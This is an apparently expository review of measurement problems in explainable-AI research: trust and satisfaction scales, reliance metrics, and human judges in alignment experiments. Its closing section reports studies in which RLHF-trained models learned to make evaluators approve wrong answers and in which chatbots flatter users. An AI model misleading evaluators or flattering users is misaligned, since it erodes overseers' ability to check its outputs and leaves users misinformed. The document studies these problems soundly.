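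Hoffman and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between items of 0.71. These figures are inconsistent under the formula for alpha. Eight items that correlate at 0.71 on average would have an alpha of 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. The 0.71 may be the average correlation between an item and the total score, which would be consistent with an alpha of 0.86. The paper does not report whose answers produced these figures. If they came from the 35 raters at the meeting, they describe opinions about which statements matter rather than satisfaction with an explanation.

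### Eight volunteers and a missing decimal place

Next, the team tested whether good explanations scored higher on the scale than bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse or contained errors and irrelevant details. Eight students and junior researchers at the institute where Hoffman worked rated the explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations.

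The printed F statistic is .455, with a p-value below .08. An F of .455 would give a p of about .53, whereas 4.55 would give about .08, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The average of 42.75 is harder to explain, since eight items rated from 1 to 5 cannot add up to more than 40. Nine items could reach 45, so the volunteers may have completed a version that still included the dropped statement instead of the published scale.

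Hoffman and colleagues tested whether ratings on their satisfaction scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones. They call this a test of discriminant validity, although they did not compare the scale with measures of other constructs. The ratings did distinguish the explanations, which is useful evidence, but the scale could still be measuring a general good impression rather than satisfaction.

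It also does not show that satisfied users understand more. In the bad explanation of hurricane forecasting, computers look up earlier hurricanes that began in the same place and choose their most frequent path. This explanation is clear, and a reader who knows nothing about the subject might find it satisfying. The good explanation describes a mathematical model of the atmosphere, with winds and pressures in many small regions. A reader who believed the bad explanation would wrongly expect the forecast to ignore today's winds. The team could have detected this by asking the volunteers to predict how a change in the wind would affect the forecast.

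The 2018 paper concludes from these results that the scale is valid. *Measures for explainable AI* is more cautious. It omits the validation figures, says that the team evaluated its measures only in small studies, and calls for more psychometric research. Its version of the scale has seven items, leaving out the one about when to trust the tool. Researchers have kept using the eight-item version. For example, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used it alongside a German trust questionnaire. That study's trust items concerned the explanation instead of the system, and a technical error removed one of them, "The explanation provides security". A user could trust an explanation to describe a poor model accurately, so such a score is weak evidence of trust in the model.

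### The trust scale

Hoffman and colleagues assembled their trust scale from existing questionnaires, a method that *Measures for explainable AI* calls "cherry-picking". Most of the eight statements came from research by Cahour and Forzy on drivers learning to use cruise control. The team took "I am wary of the [tool]" from the Jian scale, the comparison with a novice from a scale for robots, and the statement about liking the system from a questionnaire on decision aids.

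Evidence about a questionnaire does not automatically apply to a selection of its questions. Hoffman and colleagues note that the cruise control questions assume considerable experience with a system. Some statements also make two claims. A user who is confident in a tool for easy cases but thinks it works badly overall cannot accurately answer "I am confident in the [tool]. I feel that it works well."

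*Measures for explainable AI* supports the new scale by noting that older trust scales have shown high Cronbach's alpha, including in analyses of their validity. But a high alpha does not establish validity, and the original Jian paper, which the article gives as an example of such analyses, does not report alpha.

Hoffman and colleagues also argue that any trust measure for explainable AI must detect mistrust and distrust, because a good explanation should sometimes make people more doubtful. But only one item in their own scale, the wary item, is about doubt. If an explanation exposes a weakness and raises a user's wariness from 2 to 5 without changing the other answers, the average falls by less than half a point on the five-point scale. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly during a task, which would at least show when trust changes.

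Later tests used more conventional methods. Perrig and others applied factor analysis to Hoffman's trust scale and found good psychometric quality after removing one item. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, that study involved a single low-risk application, property valuation, and an AI that always behaved in a trustworthy way, so it could not show whether scores fall when a system deserves less trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the video study with 1,485 people, examined Hoffman's scale alongside the Jian scale. Both projects tested trust scales, so neither provides the missing evidence for the satisfaction scale.

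### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and others published the System Causability Scale in 2020, borrowing ideas from an established usability questionnaire. "Causability" is their term for how well an explanation gives a person a causal understanding. The ten items cover, for example, whether explanations are timely, complete, detailed enough and easy to understand. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes the scale as a measure of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction for systems that give a series of explanations.

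The System Causability Scale is broader than Hoffman's satisfaction scale because it also covers how the system delivers its explanations. This makes a total score harder to interpret, since an explanation that appears instantly but confuses people could score the same as a clear one that arrives late. *Measures for explainable AI* makes a related criticism, that the scale combines the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction. The scale is modeled on a successful usability questionnaire, but that success does not show whether these ten items belong in one score. Finding out requires a factor analysis of answers about explanations, and a test of whether people with higher scores understand causes better.

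In an experiment reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), separate groups used different explanation methods and completed a survey about them. Factor analysis suggested three dimensions, which the paper interprets as transparency, usability and simulatability (how easily a person can work through what the system will do). Their alphas ranged from 0.81 to 0.83. A combined score correlated with trust and with performance, so it measured more than whether people liked the explanations. But the analysis was exploratory, so the three dimensions still need confirmation with new participants. Even simulatability was self-rated, and people can overrate their ability to predict a system.

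### How often researchers test explanations with people

These problems arise only in papers that involve users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, put the share of such papers at 0.7%. They searched Scopus, a database of research publications, for English-language papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable, interpretable or transparent AI, and had 18,254 papers after excluding reviews.

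A second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also contained "human", "user" or a similar word shortly before a term such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the 253 remaining papers and found that 128 had tested a method with people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

Nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The calculation assumes that none of them tested explanations with people, but some surely did. The search terms did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" would count as having no human test. The search also missed tests that appeared only in the body of a paper.

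Other counts suggest that the true share is higher. Even with stricter criteria, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 suitable user studies in healthcare alone, almost two thirds of Suh and colleagues' total across all fields. Suh and colleagues also cite three smaller surveys. One found no tests with people in 23 workshop papers, another found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning, and the third found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences evaluated explanations with users.

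Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise but note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Their finding about the papers they read is more certain. Of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts used words suggesting a human evaluation, 46% had not tested their method with people.

Even very weak human tests counted. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. According to Suh and colleagues, who give no number, many evaluations only asked participants to say yes or no to whether an output was explainable, or to pick the better of two explanations when one was obviously flawed. A yes to the first question shows at most that a participant felt informed, and it may not show even that, because participants could take "explainable" to mean that an expert could explain the output.

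### What medical studies measure

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and found 13,860 records, including duplicates. They narrowed these to 274 papers on healthcare and then to 82 user studies. To qualify, a study had to use a working AI model, evaluate its explanations and recruit participants with relevant knowledge. In 75 of the 82, participants included people with medical training, who are expensive and hard to recruit.

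The studies ranged from interviews with as few as two people to surveys with more than 200, so the average of 34.5 participants describes neither well. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 people each rate two versions of an explanation, a single test has 80% power only for a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. Only 6 of these 21 papers acknowledged their sample size as a limitation.

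The reviewers observed, without giving a count, that most of the 82 studies used questionnaires their authors had written, and that almost none repeated questions from an earlier study. The reviewers classified each question by the property it measured, such as trust or usefulness. They did not systematically record which published scales the studies used, but they noticed some, including Hoffman's satisfaction scale. They suggest that such scales may be inconvenient because a single score combines several properties. Two of the studies that used standard scales reported the answers to each question instead of a combined score.

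In the classification, 33 papers measured understanding, more than measured any other property. Seventeen relied entirely on what users said about their own understanding, and only two used a questionnaire to test users' mental models. Only one of the 82 studies measured whether the explanations correctly reflected the model's reasoning. The others may show that users felt informed, but not that the explanations were accurate.

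### The case for satisfaction ratings

Satisfaction can still matter in its own right, because an accurate diagnostic system helps nobody if doctors refuse to use it. *Measures for explainable AI* reports that developers of early medical systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. It suggests that the most direct test of a system may be whether people choose to adopt it, and notes that shallow explanations may be enough to persuade them.

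This defence works only if the system deserves to be adopted, because a shallow explanation can also win acceptance for a poor system. Satisfaction ratings also reflect things other than the quality of the explanation. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe one study in which people who are easily satisfied in general were more satisfied with the explanations, and another in which more accurate models were associated with higher satisfaction. A developer who wants to know about adoption can let people choose between two systems and record their choices.

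Informal feedback is easier to justify in early design work. If four of five nurses say that a chart confuses them, the designer doesn't need a validated scale or a large sample to know that the chart should be fixed. *Position* (2020) argues that researchers can reasonably assess one or a few explanations with satisfaction ratings, but need other methods to evaluate explanations on a large scale. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise teams that can reach only a few users to interview them thoroughly instead of running a tiny quantitative study. Such feedback can guide the next version, but it can't support a claim that the explanations help users in general.

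Objective tests of understanding also have validity problems. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting its behaviour, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well but understood little of it. A good score on one task may therefore reflect a skill other than understanding.

Participants can score well on prediction tests without understanding the AI. Suppose the loan adviser is right about 80% of applications. An experienced loan officer who judges every application correctly, and predicts that the adviser will agree with her, will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. If the adviser recommends approval for most applicants, a participant can also do well by always answering "approve".

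Researchers can reduce both problems through their choice of test cases. The experienced officer's score falls to 50% if the adviser is wrong about half of the cases, and the score of the participant who always answers "approve" falls to 50% if the adviser approves half of them. *Measures for explainable AI* also recommends asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, and using more than one kind of test. Reading the reasons takes time, but it helps researchers distinguish a participant who guessed from one who noticed that large savings outweigh a falling income.

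## When ratings and behaviour disagree

High ratings of trust or satisfaction are a good sign for oversight only if people also make better decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the explanation they trusted more.

### Two ways to explain a plate of food

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each meal and was wrong about six. It explained its recommendations for half of the meals by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing photographs of four meals it classed as similar. Either explanation could reveal a mistake, for example if the list included avocados and bacon but the plate held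 apples and beets.

After exclusions, 65 people saw both kinds of explanation, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no help. The measure of trust was a single statement, "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food", which people rated from 1 to 5.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
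| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The differences in trust and in catching errors were significant, and the preference was at the threshold of significance (p = .05). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Calculated from the averages, it was 73% with lists and 74% with similar meals. These figures are close because the AI was right about most of the meals.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that trust ratings may not predict how well people perform with an AI. But in their study, people relied more on the version of the AI they said they trusted more. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a meal wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. The published averages therefore imply that people agreed with the AI on 74% of meals when it showed lists, the version they trusted more, and on 68% when it showed similar meals. They also agreed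 with the more trusted version more often when it was wrong.

In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same meals and predicted what the AI would decide. They predicted equally well with both explanations (64%), but this time they reported more trust in the AI when it showed similar meals (3.55 against 3.40). The explanation that scored higher on the same trust statement therefore differed between the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains this. People predicting the AI's decisions had to study its explanations, and they found the lists more demanding, whereas people making their own decisions could skip a demanding list and accept the recommendation.

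The main result is based on few observations. Each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation and caught on average 1.9 of them with similar meals and 1.4 with lists. The team also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. However, they repeated both experiments and report that the main results were significant again, which protects against chance findings better than a correction would.

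The evidence that explanations improve accuracy at all is weaker. People who saw explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only recommendations (p = .02). But the test treated 84 people's answers to 24 questions as 2,016 independent observations. If answers by the same person correlate at only .05, the p-value rises to about .13. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation does not have this problem, because it treated each person as one observation.

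### A clear model and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two or eight features, such as floor area. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same across conditions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

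People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. To test whether people would catch a mistake, the team included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than those who could not (p = .003). The team predicted the same result for a second experiment with lower prices, and found it.

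In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed half of the participants a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no message, but there was no significant difference among those who got the message. This is strong evidence, but only about one kind of error, because every mistake came from how the model weighted bathrooms.

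In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than their confidence in the opaque eight-feature one, but they did not follow the clear model more closely. This small difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

### One hundred decisions

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, which the invented loan study can illustrate. Anna and Ben judge the same 100 applications. For each one, they record a first decision, see the adviser's recommendation and then make a final decision. The adviser is right about 80 applications. Their first decisions are identical, and 70 of them are right. Neither Anna nor Ben ever changes a decision that the adviser agrees with.

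| First decision | Adviser | Applications | Anna follows the adviser | Ben follows the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 100 | 85 | 85 |

The usual measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the adviser, out of 100 | 85% | 85% |
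| Switch fraction | Switches to the adviser, out of 30 disagreements | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of advice | Average movement towards the adviser in disagreements | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 55% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | Right recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 8% | 16% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first decisions corrected, out of 20 | 70% | 35% |
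| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions kept, out of 10 | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy | Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 83% | 69% |

Anna and Ben have the same agreement rate, but Anna is more accurate than the adviser and Ben is less accurate than he was alone. The agreement rate also overstates the adviser's influence, since 70 of the 85 matching decisions would have been the same without the adviser. The switch fraction leaves out those 70 decisions but does not distinguish good switches from bad ones.

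Weight of advice is more useful when people give numbers. Its formula is

weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first|

If Anna first estimates a 20% risk of default, the adviser says 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. For yes-or-no decisions, switching counts as 1 and not switching as 0, so the average weight equals the switch fraction.

The last two kinds of reliance can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only described features, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Examples therefore helped people accept good advice but made them more likely to give up their own right answers. In Buçinca's experiment, examples helped people resist bad advice compared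 with ingredient lists, and neither result supports a general rule about examples.

### Too much advice or the wrong advice

Ben follows 90% of the adviser's wrong recommendations, which a researcher might call overreliance, but he also rejects 13 right ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two problems that the usual definition of appropriate reliance combines: people can follow an AI too often or too rarely, and they can follow it in the wrong cases.

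Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own decision. For both Anna and Ben, this is 50%. Guo and colleagues then compare each person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first decision and the AI's recommendation.

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
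|---|---|
| The adviser alone, which is better than the officer alone (baseline) | 80 |
| Ideal choice in every disagreement (benchmark) | 90 |
| Ideal choice with only 15 switches | 85 |
| Anna | 83 |
| Ben | 69 |

The benchmark is 90 because both the officer and the adviser are wrong about the other ten applications. Reaching it takes 20 switches in 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 67%. By this definition, Anna and Ben both rely on the adviser too little, and each loses five correct decisions as a result (90 − 85). Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The rest of the shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. Anna loses two decisions this way and Ben loses 16. To compare experiments, the framework divides both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is ten decisions here.

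The two losses need different remedies. If a manager persuaded both officers to follow the adviser every time, Ben's score would rise to 80 but Anna's would fall to 80. If Ben instead learned which recommendations to doubt, he could reach 85 without switching any more often.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Bansal and others, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve their performance, and the original team suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on the AI somewhat too much, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In the second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal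 decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' judgments. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The benchmark depends on what a person could have known. If nothing in the 30 disputed applications indicated who was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the adviser in all 30, because the adviser is right in two thirds of them, and would make 80 correct decisions. The appropriate reliance level would then be 100% instead of 67%, and the benchmark would equal the baseline. Guo and colleagues' main figures use an upper estimate of the benchmark, which comes close to judging with hindsight when every case is unique. They checked their conclusions with a lower estimate that groups similar cases. The framework covers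 only a choice between two recommendations, so it does not fit numerical estimates that fall between them.

### How scoring changes the result

Behavioural measures don't depend on how participants interpret a statement, but researchers still have to choose how to score them. Over-reliance can be the share of all wrong recommendations that a person follows, or the share they follow when their first decision was right. Anna's rate is 55% by the first definition and 10% by the second, while Ben's is 90% and 80%. The gap between them is therefore 35 or 70 percentage points for the same decisions, depending on the definition.

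When people give numerical estimates, whether they count as switching depends on the threshold for the decision. Suppose Ben puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, the adviser says 60% and he settles on 45%. He has switched from accepting the applicant to rejecting them if the bank rejects applicants above 40%, but not if its threshold is 50%. His weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases.

That measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can become very large when the two are close. Someone who moves from 39% to 45% after advice of 40% gets a weight of 6. Researchers can drop such values, cap them at 1 or keep them. Because the formula ignores direction, it also gives a weight of 0.5 to someone who starts at 20%, hears advice of 40% and moves to 10%, away from the advice.

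Recording a first answer can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment, where people made their own estimates first, the clear formula did no detectable harm. The model can also influence the first answers. In a pilot for that experiment, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing those predictions, presumably because they had learned the formula, so their weight of advice was no longer comparable with other people's. The team then collected all the first estimates before introducing the model.

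Any score that combines responses to right and wrong advice depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose an explanation makes people follow an extra 4% of all recommendations, whether right or wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they gain 3.2 appropriate decisions per hundred and lose 0.8, a net improvement of 2.4. If it is right half the time, there is no improvement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling correct from incorrect advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as an improvement in that ability.

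By the same arithmetic, the practical conclusion of the food experiment could reverse if the AI were more accurate. If it had been right about 95% of meals and people had caught errors at the same rates, they would have given 79% correct answers with lists and 77% with similar meals. People would do better with lists once the AI's accuracy passed 83%, if the lists' small advantage on correct recommendations is real. A lender that cares equally about every decision might then choose the more trusted explanation, but one that employs people to catch rare, expensive errors should not.

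Rare errors are also hard to study. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes five mistakes in 100 decisions, so each mistake a participant accepts adds 20 percentage points to their over-reliance rate. Researchers can make the AI fail more often, but participants may then become more watchful than they would be at work.

### How well trust ratings predict reliance now

The food experiment used a simulated AI, and the apartment experiment used a simple formula. More recent studies have measured whether people who trust an AI more also rely on it more, which Buçinca and colleagues did not report. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a study of dermatologists in which 224 participants received advice from an AI. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and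 colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about health advice and compared its scores with what people did. *Show me the evidence* (2026) is about fact-checking, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* is about an automated aid that recommends manoeuvres.

| Study | People | Behaviour | Correlation with trust | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 224 | Weight of advice | .24 | 6% |
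| Health advice | 385 | Reliance on advice | .37 | 14% |
| Fact-checking | About 200 | Agreement with the AI | .43 | 18% |
| Manoeuvres | 42, in two groups | Compliance with the aid | .59 and .67 | 35% and 45% |

A correlation of .37 is useful for comparing groups but poor for predicting individuals. It implies that about 62% of people with above-average trust also rely on the AI more than average, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated. The highest correlations come from by far the smallest study, which had about 21 people per group, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of .59 runs from roughly .2 to .8.

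The dermatology study also measured good and bad reliance separately. People with more trust had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so they accepted a larger share of both the advice that corrected them and the advice that misled them. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variance in these measures, but its F statistics imply only 5.9% and 4.4%. The reported percentages closely match the correlations in size (.24 and −.21), so the paper probably gives the correlations without squaring them.

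In the fact-checking figures, trust and agreement correlate at .43 overall but at −.35, −.17 and −.35 within the three experimental groups. This is possible if the groups with more trust also agreed with the AI much more often. But differences between groups would have to account for roughly half of the variation in both trust and agreement, which would be an extraordinary effect for a change of explanation. It seems more likely that a sign was reversed or one variable was scored differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlations but calls the rating "subjective reliance" instead of trust, which makes an attitude sound like behaviour. Readers may also take the two names for two constructs, an error psychologists call the jangle fallacy.

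Recent meta-analyses mostly examine relationships other than the one between trust ratings and behaviour. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predict people's intention to use AI. Neither result concerns whether people follow AI advice. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed how trust relates to behaviour for automation in general, and described the average correlation across people as "quite low". It also found that when automation became more dependable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of it.

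Part of the weakness may lie in the behavioural measures. Random error in either measure lowers a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(score reliability of trust × score reliability of behaviour)

Measurement error can make trust ratings and behaviour appear less related than they are. If their true correlation is .50, and the reliability is .90 for the questionnaire but .40 for a behavioural measure based on a few decisions, the observed correlation would be .50 × √(.90 × .40), or .30. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against questionnaires than it appears, unless researchers also report how consistent the behaviour was.

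The timing of a rating also matters, because a rating given at the end of a task may reflect how the task went. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead compares the trust people report after one problem with whether they accept the AI's advice on the next, so the rating comes before the behaviour it should predict.

### Whether behaviour can replace a questionnaire

Researchers who defend questionnaires cite Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance to argue that measuring behaviour cannot replace asking for a rating. Suppose a bank makes loan officers write a report whenever they overrule an AI adviser. An officer who distrusts the adviser may follow it anyway to avoid the paperwork. If the bank drops the rule, her behaviour may change at once, and only a question about her attitude would have revealed that risk beforehand. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), based on interviews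 with students and think-aloud recordings, similarly reports that, partly for social reasons, the students relied heavily on AI and seldom on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more.

Behaviour is also hard to score when there is no right answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes may be the case for personal and moral advice. Researchers can still count how often people follow such advice, but they cannot calculate over-reliance without deciding what they should have done.

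The opposing argument is that oversight depends on what people do. A supervisor who reports a healthy distrust of a system but approves everything it produces prevents no harm. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, finds that reliance does not consistently fall when reported trust falls. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

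Whether a study should measure ratings or behaviour depends on the conclusion it aims to support. A study of whether doctors would welcome a system needs to measure their attitudes. Counting how often they accept its advice and calling the result trust would repeat the jingle fallacy. A study that recommends a form of supervision needs to show that supervisors catch errors, which trust scores cannot establish. Buçinca and colleagues similarly recommend using ratings to complement measures of performance, not replace them.

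Researchers can check people's estimates of a system's accuracy, but even a correct estimate of overall accuracy does not guarantee good decisions. Anna and Ben could both know that the adviser is right 80% of the time, and Ben would still make 14 more mistakes than Anna because he doubts it in the wrong cases. Asking about trust instead may add little. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate an AI's assessments of skin lesions for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The three ratings correlated at .87 to .93, so for a single case, a question about trust may yield little more than an estimate of accuracy.

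## Human judges in AI alignment experiments

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it depends on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people approve of wrong answers that sound convincing, this training rewards the first model for sounding convincing.

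Researchers cannot determine how serious this problem is by testing the model alone. They also need to know whether people can tell correct output from merely convincing output, and whether training the model on human approval makes that harder. They study both questions with human judges, whose answers raise many of the same measurement problems as answers to a trust questionnaire.

### Approval as a measure of correctness

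In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a reading task, evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators rated their confidence that the model was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval.

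The reading task had 35 evaluators, hired through a freelancing site, and the programming task had ten students. Each task used 250 questions, so every model received at least 250 judgments. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and did not know which model had produced an output.

The team could score these judgments because it knew the right answers. Readers without a time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each that a correct program had to pass.

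| What training rewarded | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

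The models' answers barely became more correct. After the models were trained with the flawed reward, evaluators made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. When the team instead rewarded models for being correct, approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase.

The programming task also shows how well approval measures correctness. Two evaluators' judgments of the same program correlated at .63, while an evaluator's judgment correlated at .59 with whether the program passed the two simplest tests and at only .49 with whether it was correct. Averaging the judgments of many evaluators would remove their individual inconsistencies but not the errors they share. The standard correction for measurement error (.49 / √.63) implies that even this average would correlate with correctness at only about .62.

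Because of the time limit, the reading task measures judgment under severe time pressure. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. This pressure is realistic for hurried chatbot users giving feedback, but less so for an expert who can spend an afternoon checking an answer.

The pay scheme also discouraged programmers from admitting doubt. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 for claiming certainty ($9 if right and $1 if wrong), $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme discouraged "unsure" answers and warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as probabilities.

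### Why 1,000 judgments are not 1,000 observations

If 20 people each judge 50 answers, the study collects 1,000 judgments. But a gullible person will approve many wrong answers, and a suspicious one will reject many right ones. Judgments by the same person therefore resemble one another, so an additional judgment from that person provides less information than one from someone new.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between people. If each person makes *m* judgments, the design effect is

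design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

The effective sample size is the number of independent judgments that would be as informative as the judgments collected. It equals the number of judgments collected divided by the design effect. With 50 judgments per judge and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so 1,000 judgments have an effective sample size of 1,000 / 5.9, or about 170.

| People | Judgments each | Total judgments | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 |
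|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With only 20 people, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200 at this ρ, however many answers they judge. An analysis that ignores the correlation between each person's judgments makes standard errors too small by a factor of √5.9, or 2.4. If it gave p = .05 for a difference between two groups, the correct p-value would be about .42. Buçinca's food experiment had this fault in its test of whether explanations improve accuracy.

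The formula applies when separate groups of people judge each condition. If the same people judge both, their general gullibility largely cancels out, and the remaining uncertainty depends on how much the difference between conditions varies from person to person. In either design, researchers can calculate one score per person in each condition and compare those scores, or fit a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between people directly.

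Wen and colleagues used the first method, comparing each evaluator's error rate before and after training. The p-values were .003 for both reading comparisons and .049 for programming, and all three remain significant after Holm's correction. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after training, but ten people are a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect among programmers in general.

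Judgments can also cluster by question, because an especially persuasive wrong answer may fool almost everyone. Averaging each person's judgments does not correct for this clustering, but with 250 questions per task, the study at least doesn't depend on a handful of unusual questions.

### Ratings of flattering answers

Approval can also mislead developers when there is no clear right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. Its three preregistered experiments had 2,405 participants in total, all in the United States.

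In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in the role of the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

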